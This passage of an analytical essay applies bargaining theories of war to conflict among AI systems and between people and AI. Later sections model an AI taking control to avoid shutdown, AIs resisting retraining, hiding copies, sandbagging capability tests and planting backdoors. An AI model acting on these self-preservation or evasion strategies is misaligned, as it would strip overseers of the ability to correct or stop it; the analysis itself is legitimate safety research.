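War can also break out when both sides agree on who would win. Suppose A still has a 0.6 chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, but doesn't know whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. A makes one demand, and B either accepts or fights. B will accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, assuming it gives in when indifferent, but will accept a demand for 0.9 only if war would cost it 0.3. If A thinks there is a 70% chance of that, the larger demand brings it an average of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, compared with 0.7 for the smaller one. If A is rational, it will therefore make the larger demand and accept a 30% chance of a war it doesn't want.

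B can't solve this by announcing that it is willing to fight, because a B that dreads war would make the same announcement. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and took little notice. To be convincing, a signal has to require a greater sacrifice than a bluffer would accept, as mobilising an army does, but such signals can themselves raise the risk of war.

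How much of this applies to AI systems depends on whether they can show one another their strength and goals. A system that can prove how much it values peace relative to war has an option that the Russian minister lacked, but it may have the same reasons as Japan for not using it.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

Rational parties could end up fighting over something they can't divide. Fearon mentions the dispute over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, which helped cause the Franco-Prussian War, and notes that nobody seems to have suggested that the candidates take turns. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could explain a war in principle but doubts that it often does, because the parties can usually compensate the loser in some other way or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have for construction contracts.

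Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation for war. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery. In the example above, A has a 60% chance of winning the prize and B has a 40% chance, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. A lottery with the same odds and no fighting would be worth 0.6 to A instead of 0.5, and 0.4 to B instead of 0.3. But the parties have no way to bind themselves to the result, so the loser of the draw can still go to war.

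The same argument applies to agents that enjoy risk. Suppose each side values a share of the prize at the square of its size, so half is worth a quarter as much as the whole. A would then insist on at least 0.71 and B on at least 0.55, and no division satisfies both. They would still prefer the lottery to war, because it avoids the losses from fighting. This matters for AI because a system's attitude to risk might differ greatly from a person's. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that most people value each extra gain less than the last, whereas an AI system might value them all equally and accept all-or-nothing bets. Valuing all gains equally would not by itself eliminate the bargaining range, because Fearon's result already allows for it.

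A self-modifying system might be able to bind itself to the result of a lottery by rewriting its code before the draw so that it could not fight if it lost. Indivisible prizes should be a minor problem for systems that can make such changes and prove to each other that they have made them.

### A list of causes

In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni extended Fearon's analysis into a taxonomy of costly conflict between agents that maximise expected utility. They believe the taxonomy is complete apart from a few implausible cases.

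| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | One side doesn't know the other's strength or resolve, and the other can't or won't reveal it | A demands 0.9 from a B that will fight |
| Inability to commit | Both want a deal, but at least one would gain by breaking it | The one-shot prisoner's dilemma |
| Indivisible prize and no lottery | Every available settlement leaves one side preferring war | Two countries that both claim a holy site |
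| A bad equilibrium | Each correctly expects the other not to cooperate | Both defect in the stag hunt |
| Miscoordination | Each acts on a reasonable but wrong guess about the other's strategy | Both drivers go straight in chicken |
| Fear of a player that punishes cooperation | One side thinks that offering to cooperate could leave it worse off than plain defection | A player submits DefectBot when it could have submitted FairBot |

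The argument for completeness builds on the commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues, which guarantees an efficient equilibrium if nobody has private information and the players can make conditional commitments and use a shared lottery. So if every equilibrium of a game involves conflict, the players must lack information, commitment or a lottery. If a peaceful equilibrium exists and they fight anyway, either they have settled into a worse equilibrium or they are not in equilibrium at all. The last two rows of the table cover the second possibility. The most dangerous form of miscoordination is probably a clash between incompatible commitments, in which each side has committed to a demand that the other has committed to reject.

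Agents may also fight because conflict isn't costly for one of them. An agent might want only to make its rival worse off, or be so unforgiving that it would rather punish the rival forever than accept anything less than its preferred settlement. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely but thinks milder versions would make every other cause of conflict more dangerous, because they shrink the bargaining range. If each side in the original example values a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to itself, the range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to roughly 0.57–0.63. If each side values the two equally, the range closes.

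An AI system could become spiteful without anyone intending it. Training can favour spite if it rewards an agent for beating its opponents instead of for doing well. A system that learns its values from people might also copy a bias towards conflict that those people would reject on reflection.

### Is the list complete?

The table can be tested against conflicts that don't seem to fit it. Powell describes one in which two systems fight because keeping the peace uses up too much. Suppose two equally matched systems share something worth 1, and each must use 0.15 to guard its half for as long as the other exists. Peace leaves each with 0.35. If fighting uses up 0.1 for each side, war is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each, because each has an even chance of winning everything and the winner no longer needs guards. Both therefore prefer war to the armed peace, even though they know everything about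 each other. This case belongs in the second row of the table, because they could do without guards and have 0.5 each if they were able to commit to leaving each other alone.

Three systems can have a reason to fight even when two would not. Suppose they are dividing a prize worth 1, and any two can attack the third and take the whole prize, losing 0.1 in total. However the three divide it, the two with the smallest shares have at most two thirds between them, and they could have 0.9 by attacking. So some pair always has a reason to fight. This problem too would disappear if all three could bind themselves never to gang up.

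The taxonomy passes these tests partly because "inability to commit" covers so many cases. As Dafoe recounts, Powell argued that nearly every failure of cooperation is a commitment problem, since parties that could bind themselves to accept a judge's ruling would have no reason to fight. Powell also warned that calling a failure a commitment problem explains little without identifying the mechanism, such as a fast shift in power or an advantage to striking first.

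Clifton's taxonomy leaves out some conflicts because it treats each party as a single agent that reasons correctly. The economist Chris Blattman has a different list of five causes of war, which Wiblin and Harris (2022) summarise in *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen*. Both lists include uncertainty and commitment problems, and Blattman's "intangible incentives", such as a desire for revenge, resemble Clifton's conflict-prone preferences. Blattman's other two causes are misperception and leaders who personally lose little from a war, which Clifton's assumptions rule out.

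Both could matter for AI. The commenter who brought up Fearon saw no reason why a superintelligence had to be a single agent. If the part that chooses war can keep the benefits and leave the losses to other parts, it may choose a war that is bad for the whole. Misperception looks even more relevant to language-model agents, which make obvious mistakes about what others intend. For these agents, the list is a useful but incomplete guide to what can go wrong.

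It also doesn't predict how often conflict will happen. In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a given dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance. For example, A's demand for 0.9 leads to peace with one kind of B and war with another.

### Merging instead of fighting

A value merger would remove several of these causes at once. *Values handshakes*, a page on LessWrong, quotes a version in which rival superintelligences merge into one that holds both sets of values, weighted by each side's strength or chance of victory. They could instead divide the universe by treaty, but if they trusted each other, a merger would be more attractive because a single successor would have no rival to guard against and no treaty to break. A merger would also avoid the risk that the losing side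 of a war, with nothing left to protect, would do something catastrophic to spite the winner.

One commenter told Slepnev that there is no way to combine two utility functions. Slepnev answered that the successor could maximise a weighted sum of them, with weights set by bargaining. That works mathematically, but the weights needn't match the share of resources each system's goal receives. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants thumbtacks, each values every extra unit as much as the last, and both products take the same resources to make. A successor that gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and thumbtacks 0.4 will make only paperclips, because each one adds more to the sum. B gets nothing, and would have done better to fight. If instead each system's utility grows with the logarithm of its product, the successor will divide its resources 60–40. With other goals, the parties would have to negotiate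 the output itself or draw lots.

Turchin raised a different objection, asking why a system would merge with a paperclip maximiser that it could simply switch off. Slepnev replied that if the war would destroy resources worth X, it was better to merge and use X/2 for paperclips. Turchin then pointed out that this rewards the paperclip maximiser for making itself harder to destroy, which could start an arms race and then a war. Slepnev thought that the two systems would factor the predicted losses from any arms race into their bargain, so neither would need to build the weapons.

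Slepnev's answer is right if each side can tell what the other could have built. Otherwise a system may have to build the weapon to prove that it can, causing some of the waste that the merger was supposed to prevent. Slepnev conceded that bargaining between AIs is a very hard problem about which "we know almost nothing".

Dafoe credits Carl Shulman with the most compelling account of how AI could solve commitment problems. It depends on each side verifying that their joint successor isn't secretly biased towards the other. But Dafoe also notes that a builder might hide a backdoor subtle enough that the other side could read the whole network and miss it, and that this backdoor could flip the successor's goals under some rare condition.

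### Revealing secrets on condition

The merger still requires each side to learn how strong the other is. Slepnev suggested a way to deal with a side's reluctance to reveal its strength. Suppose A says it has a hidden advantage that it would lose by revealing it. B can commit to giving A a larger share if A proves the claim. For example, B could let A watch it build a successor that contains this promise. Another commenter objected that B would have to expose its successor's code, which would reveal B's own secrets, and that A gives away information just by mentioning an advantage.

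DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) proved a theorem about this kind of exchange in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. They start from an example in which an honest offer of inspection fails. Two countries dispute a territory, and Country 2's army may be strong or weak. The following figures fit their description. The territory is worth 1, each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, and Country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. A strong Country 2 will therefore accept any offer of at least 0.5, and a weak one any offer of at least 0.1. If Country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is less than two thirds, its best offer is 0.1, and a strong Country 2 will fight rather than accept it.

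Inspectors could reveal the strength of Country 2's army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 would gain 0.2 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 0.3 from an attack on the wrong one, so it would never attack without knowing which was which. Once it knew, it would attack, and Country 2 would lose, say, 0.3. A strong Country 2 therefore ends up with 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it admits the inspectors, compared with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 if it fights. It keeps them out and the countries go to war, even though both would have preferred to split the territory 60–40 in Country 2's favour with no sneak attack.

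In the castle game, a system that could not lie revealed that its castle was weak by staying silent. Here silence reveals less, because a strong country also has a reason to stay silent.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each player submit a device that reads the other players' devices, then determines what to reveal to each player and what to do. In the two-country case, Country 2's device opens the gates only if Country 1's device already commits Country 1 to the 60–40 split and to leaving the weak point alone. If a player submits any other device, the other players reveal nothing to it and punish it. They prove that an equilibrium of this kind can reach any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every player, whatever its private information, at least what it could get while the others punished it.

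The assumptions are demanding:

- A player can withhold its private information but cannot misstate it.
- Each device can make both its disclosures and its actions depend on the other devices.
- The players start with the same beliefs about what private information anyone might have.
- They share a source of random numbers that none of them can rig.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also wrote a program that serves the same purpose as these devices without requiring an exact match. It extends Oesterheld's simulation method, so others can exploit it slightly. If its chance of cooperating outright is 1%, a player can gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by using a different program.

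One proposal is to use a secure box to keep code from leaking secrets. Each system puts a copy of itself inside, and the copies read each other's code and report only what the systems have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it. This arrangement doesn't need anyone to judge the dispute, though it does require both systems to trust the box.

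The theorem answers the commenter's worry in principle, because A never reveals its secret to a B that is free to misuse it. But it doesn't guarantee peace, since worse equilibria remain, as with the other folk theorems, and the players have to agree on which efficient outcome they want. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough to meet the conditions. They add that separately trained neural networks may be unable to read each other's commitments unless their developers plan for it.

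### Will advanced AI systems be good enough at cooperating?

Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that as AI systems approach and pass human ability, they will become good enough at cooperating with each other to overcome even global coordination problems. He attributes the case for it to Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman. If the hypothesis is true, people can concentrate on making AI systems safe and leave cooperation to the systems.

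The hypothesis concerns AI systems' skill at finding deals that benefit both sides. It doesn't require them to be kind to each other, and a system that bargains for an owner should be loyal to that owner. There is good reason to expect this skill, because it is useful for almost any goal, so developers and competition will both favour it. AI systems can also exchange far more information than people can, and a system can let others test a copy of it to see which bargains it accepts.

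Dafoe doubts this and points out that people have advantages too. They share a biology and much of a culture, they want a fairly narrow range of things, and two democracies can read each other's newspapers. AI systems might have much stranger goals, and a system has little reason to let a rival read its internals during a negotiation. Cooperation among AI systems could also harm people, who might be shut out of deals the systems make at machine speed.

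Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable systems might still fight, and the most immediate is time pressure. Suppose two evenly matched systems could each build a transparent successor, but the work would set back the builder's other plans. If both build one, they reach a deal worth 0.5 each. If neither does, they stay opaque and fight, for an average of 0.4 each. If only one does, they still fight, but the builder's chance of winning falls to 0.3, so it gets 0.2 on average and its rival gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither system builds the successor. The argument is strong for a close race between newly powerful systems and weaker later, when becoming transparent takes a smaller share of each system's resources.

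The order in which AI systems gain abilities could cause the same failure even without a race. Starting a destructive conflict may require less skill than designing a trustworthy successor or examining a rival's mind. If so, AI systems will for a time be able to do great damage but be no better than people at making binding agreements. Dafoe wants researchers to shorten that period by working on cooperative skill early. He describes Yudkowsky and Soares as preferring systems that are brilliant at materials science but naive about strategy, since people could manage them more easily. The choice depends on whether one is more afraid of AI systems fighting each other or of their outwitting people. Clifton also warns that a modest improvement in the ability to make credible commitments might increase the losses from conflict by encouraging systems to commit to more threats.

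The third reason would apply even to mature systems with plenty of time. A civilisation of AIs might be so complex that others could find out how willing it is to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of it, and nobody could be sure it had disclosed everything.

This last limit seems the least serious, because two systems don't need perfect knowledge to avoid a war. In Fearon's model, disagreement about who would win rules out a deal only when it is larger than the combined costs of fighting. If a war would cost each side 0.4, their estimates of A's chances could differ by almost 0.8 and both would still prefer some deal to war. Uncertainty about a rival's resolve is harder to get rid of. If war cost A 0.4 instead of 0.1 in the earlier example, A would demand 0.9 only if it thought B was more than 71% likely to give in, up from 50%. The higher cost makes A more careful, but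 A may still accept a chance of war as high as 28%.

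## When does striking first pay?

Fearon's basic model assumes that A's chance of winning is the same whoever starts the war and never changes. If either assumption fails, there may be no peaceful deal that both sides would keep, even if they know everything about each other. A system strikes preemptively when it expects the other side to attack soon and wants to attack first. It strikes preventively when it expects the other side to grow stronger and would rather fight now than later. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was preventive because Israel was trying to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons, not to head off an attack with weapons Iraq already had.

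### When the first blow changes the odds

Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Repeated play doesn't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

Suppose A and B are sharing something worth 1. Let f be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and s its chance if B attacks first. War costs them c_A and c_B. A peaceful split that gives A a share x will last only if neither side gains from a surprise attack:

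- A does not gain if x ≥ f − c_A.
- B does not gain if 1 − x ≥ 1 − s − c_B, which is the same as x ≤ s + c_B.

Some share meets both conditions only if f − c_A ≤ s + c_B, which rearranges to

f − s ≤ c_A + c_B.

If f − s is greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, at least one side will gain by attacking, however they split the prize.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks first (f) and 0.4 if B does (s), and war leaves each side 0.1 worse off. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.6. B wins 60% of the time when it attacks first, so it will attack unless it gets at least 0.5. Together they need 1.1, but there is only 1 to share, so no split will last. If war leaves each side 0.2 worse off, A needs 0.5 and B needs 0.4, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.6 will last.

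Even in the first case, both sides would prefer an enforceable deal to a war. Suppose they agree on a 55–45 split in A's favour, and A would win 55% of the time if both attacked at once. Their payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| War costs 0.1 each | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.50 |
| A attacks | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they fight and both end up with less than the deal would have given them.

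A first-strike advantage creates a commitment problem only if striking first changes the odds of winning. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows, but Fearon shows that this creates no commitment problem. Weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely, and stalemate less likely, may even discourage war between sides that care mainly about survival. So a cyberattack that takes few resources but would leave the odds unchanged is less of a threat to peace than one that takes many resources but would disable the victim.

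Fearon doubts that this mechanism often causes war by itself. In 1914, European leaders had extreme views about the advantage of attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same military technology. He thinks first-strike advantages more often contribute to war by narrowing the bargaining range, which makes bluffing and secrecy more dangerous. But a self-modifying system might acquire a decisive form of attack overnight, and the years of peace before then would not show that peace could last once the system had that attack.

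### Fear of a surprise attack

If war costs each side 0.2 in the same example, the game becomes a stag hunt.

| War costs 0.2 each | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.20, 0.40 |
| A attacks | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.25 |

Neither side now wants to attack a rival that is waiting, but with these payoffs each side should attack if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to attack.

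The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy if the burglar left quietly. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects to be shot, so each has a reason to fire first.

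A few real aggressors can set off this fear in a whole population. Suppose that one AI system in ten will attack whatever happens. Another tenth will attack if they think the chance that a rival will attack is above 5%, another tenth if they think it is above 15%, and so on up to 85%. Nobody can tell which systems are which. The aggressors make the chance of an attack 10%, so the most nervous tenth attacks too. That raises the chance to 20%, so the next tenth attacks, and so on until every system attacks, although nine in ten would have preferred peace. If the most nervous tenth had attacked only when the chance was above 15%, only the aggressors would have attacked.

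Fearon considers it far-fetched that two states would go to war because of a stag hunt alone, since they could talk to each other. He also cites a 1989 paper by Powell arguing that reciprocal fear does not build up this way between rational adversaries. These objections are convincing when both sides know each other's payoffs, but less so when some rivals are aggressive and nobody can tell which, because an aggressor would also say it wanted peace. Talking also takes time, and Goldstein points out that AI systems may make decisions very quickly, forcing people to decide quickly too and make more mistakes.

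### When one side is growing stronger

A preventive strike doesn't require any advantage from attacking first. In Fearon's model of such a strike, A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, with a discount factor of δ. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and will rise permanently to p₂ in the next period. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, and B loses a one-time amount, c_B, by fighting.

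If B fights now, it expects

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B.

If B waits, A will use its greater strength to demand as much as B will concede without fighting. That comes to p₂ + c_B(1 − δ) in every later period. The most A can offer in compensation is the whole prize in the current period, so waiting is worth at most

1 + δ[1 − p₂ − c_B(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ)

to B. Setting the first expression greater than the second and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives the condition for a preventive war:

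δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

Suppose δ is 0.9, war costs B as much as one period's prize, and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.8. The left side of the condition is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01, so B attacks. Fighting is worth 6 times one period's prize to B, and waiting at most 1.9 times. A would rather make concessions than fight, but even giving B the whole prize for one period isn't enough, and B can't rely on A to be generous once A is stronger.

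In this model, B attacks because peace would give it only a tenth of the prize each period, not because it fears that A will attack it later. Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Even if Russia never attacked, it would be able to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back, but once it was stronger it would have had a reason to break the promise.

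The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argued that rational agents may be able to avoid war when power shifts continuously. In the example above, the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 could happen peacefully if it were spread over eight periods in small enough steps. A would have to leave B almost the whole prize in the meantime, but A would still do better than by fighting.

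Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive war, preemptive attack and disputes over things that affect future power. In the first-strike example, A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.4 if A gives up its chance to attack first and B then attacks. That drop is also a sudden loss of power.

### Could a system promise not to improve?

Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power relative to people for three reasons. More data and computing power have made models predictably more accurate, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. This self-improvement could shift power unusually fast, because each improvement could make the next one come sooner.

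Whether a rival AI system gains by striking first depends on how fast it grows compared with the other. Suppose A and B start out equally capable, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined capability. If both double in capability every month, the odds stay even. If A doubles every month and B every two months, A's chance of winning rises to two thirds after two months and 80% after four. B may therefore have a reason to attack early, even though it is improving quickly too.

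*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's account of war to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems significantly raise the risk that one state will attack another before the other succeeds. The post calls this preemptive war, but a war motivated by fear of what a rival will become is preventive.

A rising system could try to avoid an attack by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away or restrict the sources of its new strength. A self-modifying system could promise to stop improving, but there are several reasons why its rivals might not believe it:

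- The improvement may be hard to see. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any change to its underlying language model, so an inspector who checked only the model would have missed it.
- A system could do the work on hardware that its rivals don't know about, or build a successor there.
- The system could deliberately do badly on tests of its ability.
- If improvement is fast, a rival may discover a violation only after it has lost the ability to respond. Monthly inspections would be of little use if a system could become dominant in a week.

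Goldstein thinks compromise is difficult here because even a limited right to self-improvement is a limited shift in power. Fearon's analysis is a little more encouraging. He finds that states bargaining over territory that would make its owner stronger can end up at war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a sudden jump in the odds of winning. AI systems could divide computing power much more finely than a strategic hill or island, so they could exchange it in small steps. Large data centres are also easier to observe than changes to code. But a limit on hardware wouldn't prevent a sudden improvement in software, so it would have to leave a wide margin for unseen improvements.

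### Models of conflict between people and AI systems

Three recent works apply this kind of reasoning to conflict between people and advanced AI systems that have their own goals and can reason strategically. None of them models today's language-model agents or a war between two AIs.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another. It defines an attack as an attempt to disable the other side permanently, so a company attacks an AI system by shutting it down or retraining it to have different goals.

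| | People ignore AIs | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs ignore people | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| AIs attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

The choice of whether to attack is another prisoner's dilemma under four assumptions: a successful attack brings a large gain, attacks use up resources, attacking is better than defending, and a war in which both sides attack does the most damage. Companies own AI systems under current law. A system that partly pursues its own goals is worth less to its owner than an obedient replacement, so it can expect its owner to replace it and has a reason to resist.

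Salib and Goldstein show that giving AI systems a legal right not to be shut down would prevent war only for some payoffs. People would still make the systems work for them, but would have to treat them well enough that obeying was worth more to the systems than the 1,000 they would get from a war. People would also need to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the systems alone. A total of 5,000 can meet both conditions, for example with 1,500 for the systems and 3,500 for people, but a total of 3,999 cannot.

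Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce many small trades, such as computing time for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 of them are worth more than the 5,000 either side could get by attacking. The game then becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

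The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only if the discount is below 0.06% per exchange. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future trade is worth only 3,000 in total, and no number of exchanges is enough. Systems that trade thousands of times a day could easily stay below the 0.06% limit, but systems that depend on a few large deals might not.

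Goldstein also warns that a war between people and AI systems could be hard to limit. Armies sometimes spare each other's civilians because both sides have civilians to protect, and they stop at coastlines and borders because both sides recognise them. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

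Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a single AI system that earns a reward r in each period and has a chance h of being shut down. It can instead pay a cost C to take control permanently. If its discount factor is γ, taking control is better when

γr/(1 − γ) − C > r/[1 − γ(1 − h)].

With a reward of 1 per period, a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 50 to the system and taking control is worth 99 − C, where C is the loss from taking control. The system therefore takes control if C is less than about 49 periods' reward. Saklakov concludes that peace cannot be stable if the system would do at least as well by taking control as by cooperating, because people would foresee the danger and try to shut it down first.

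This result depends heavily on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, a takeover would need about a 51% chance of success to be worthwhile, even if succeeding involved no losses. The result depends just as much on the threat of shutdown. If people could guarantee that they would never shut the system down, cooperating would be worth 100, and the system would have no reason to take control, even if it could do so without losses. The conflict in this model is therefore largely a commitment problem, since people may be unable to make that guarantee believable.

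### What carries over to rival AI systems?

Fearon's two conditions apply to any pair of agents that can fight over something, including two AIs. The models of conflict between people and AI systems apply less fully to two AIs. An AI system doesn't normally own its rival or have a legal right to switch it off, so it lacks the motive that Salib and Goldstein attribute to AI companies. Saklakov mentions that several AI systems might work together against people or compete with each other, but leaves the analysis to future work.

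Two AI systems may also find it easier to limit a war. If both have data centres, stored copies and human customers, each can agree not to attack the other's in return for the same restraint. They may be better at judging each other's strength too, if they can read each other's code.

Trade may protect an AI system less than it protects people. Suppose a strong system can do 100 units of research or 10 units of maintenance in an hour, while a weak one can do 1 unit of research or 5 of maintenance. An hour of maintenance by the weak system saves the strong one half an hour, or 50 units of research. Both gain if the strong system does between 1 and 50 units of research for the weak one in return. Salib and Goldstein use this principle, comparative advantage, to argue that people could have something to sell even to AI systems that are better than them at everything. But if the strong system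 could seize the weak one's hardware and run a copy of itself there, it would gain 100 units of research an hour, which it could not do with a human worker. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade with people could also stop being worthwhile if AI systems were short of something people need to survive, such as energy.

Salib and Goldstein accept, however, that other assumptions would produce a stag hunt or a game of chicken. Two AI systems might depend on each other, for example, if one ran the power supply and the other made the chips. If this dependence reduced the value of a successful attack in their first table from 5,000 to 2,500 for each side, the game would be a stag hunt without any change in the law. The dependence would have to be mutual, because if only one side's gain from attacking fell, the other would still attack, and the dependent side would then do better by attacking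 too.

As long as people remain strong enough to enforce the law, they can also keep the peace between AI systems. Courts could enforce contracts between the systems, and governments could punish a system that attacked another. Two systems beyond human control would need some other protection from each other.

### Retaliation, hidden copies and inspection

Attacking a system is less worthwhile if it can retaliate. In the example where each side loses 0.1 in a war, each side gains only 0.05 by attacking a rival that is waiting. If the attacker would lose another 0.5 to retaliation, a 10% chance of retaliation would cancel that gain. A defender can therefore deter an attack without being certain to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that a global off-switch for AI could discourage an attack even if it worked only some of the time.

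A threat to retaliate may not be believable, because a system that has already lost may gain nothing by carrying it out. One solution is to make retaliation automatic. Salib and Goldstein mention Russia's "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead, and suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. This would harm the AIs badly and people much less. Two AIs could make similar threats against each other, but a false alarm would be a disaster for both because both would need the chips. A self-modifying system could also give itself a preference for retaliating, as in the exception that Omohundro credited to Shulman.

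A system is harder to destroy in one blow if it keeps copies in many places. If it has ten hidden copies and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, the attacker has only about a 35% chance of finding them all. This assumes that finding each copy is independent of finding the others, but a flaw shared by every copy could let the attacker disable them all at once. An attacker can also hide copies of itself, which would make retaliation less of a deterrent.

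Hidden copies also make it harder to avoid a preventive war. B can't confirm that A has stopped improving unless it knows where A's copies are, but if A reveals where they are, B is more likely to win by attacking first. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of two countries, inspectors created the same danger by learning an army's weak point. Two AI systems might do better if a third party inspected them and reported only whether each had kept to its limits, provided that neither could bribe or break into the inspector.

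## Can early commitments cause the conflict they are meant to prevent?

Automatic retaliation deters an attack only if the attacker learns about it before deciding whether to attack. Other binding threats and demands also work only if rivals learn about them before deciding what to do, so each system has a reason to commit before its rivals decide. If all the systems reason this way, they may all commit before seeing what the others have committed to. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*, though people had discussed versions of the problem since 2009. The argument concerns idealised agents that can make binding commitments, not current language-model agents.

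### Bullies and cowards

The race arises among agents that choose actions solely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than philosophers usually intend. Such an agent doesn't care how its present options came about, even if a rival's threat has left it with only bad ones. It gives in to a believable threat unless doing so would damage its reputation too much, and it makes threats whenever it expects others to give in without retaliating. Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as both cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

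"First" refers to the order in which the systems learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose A predicts that B will bind itself next week to demanding 80% of a shared resource, and A scales back its own claim today. B counts as first, even though it hasn't committed to anything yet. If instead A bound itself ten years ago and B binds itself today without knowing that, neither is first, and their commitments may conflict. Knowledge can therefore be a disadvantage, because a system that understands its rival well will adapt to the rival's demands, which an ignorant system can't do. This gives a system a reason to commit before it has thought much about others.

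Self-modification makes it much easier for an agent to bind itself to a commitment. Kokotajlo's human example is Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride*, whose lifelong commitment to revenge came from his father's murder. An AI system could commit itself just by altering its code. It could also make itself "updateless", meaning it would follow whatever policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Kokotajlo compares this to making a whole set of commitments at once.

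*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that the first highly capable systems, if they are built like today's, may be too opaque to prove to one another that they are bound by their commitments. A system that can't prove this has less reason to race to commit first. But if it commits because it overestimates how convincing it is, it will win no concessions and will still be unable to back down.

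Even AI systems that can verify each other's commitments may do so too late to avoid a clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Suppose that they split the resource evenly if neither locks in a demand, that a system facing a known commitment settles for 40%, and that a clash leaves both with nothing. Each then gains by locking in its demand if it thinks the chance that the other has done so is below 20%. In the equilibrium where each locks in its demand at random with a probability of 20%, they clash in 4% of encounters. If the demands were 80%, they would clash in 36%, as in the earlier game over $100.

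### Two definitions of fairness

Systems can also clash when they commit only to defending themselves. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems think about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. The first counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the second uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. When they meet many years later, they fight an all-out war that neither can call off.

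Both solutions are standard answers to how two parties should divide the gains from a deal. The Nash solution, from 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, is the best outcome in which both parties get the same fraction of the most each could have gained.

Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but a simple case shows how the two can conflict. Suppose A and B are dividing one unit of a resource, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. B's utility is proportional to its share. A's utility, u, is the square root of its share, so each equal increase adds less than the last. To get utility u, A needs u² of the resource, which leaves at most 1 − u² for B.

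The Nash solution maximises u(1 − u²), or u − u³. This is highest where its derivative, 1 − 3u², equals zero, so u = 1/√3, or about 0.577. B then gets 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667.

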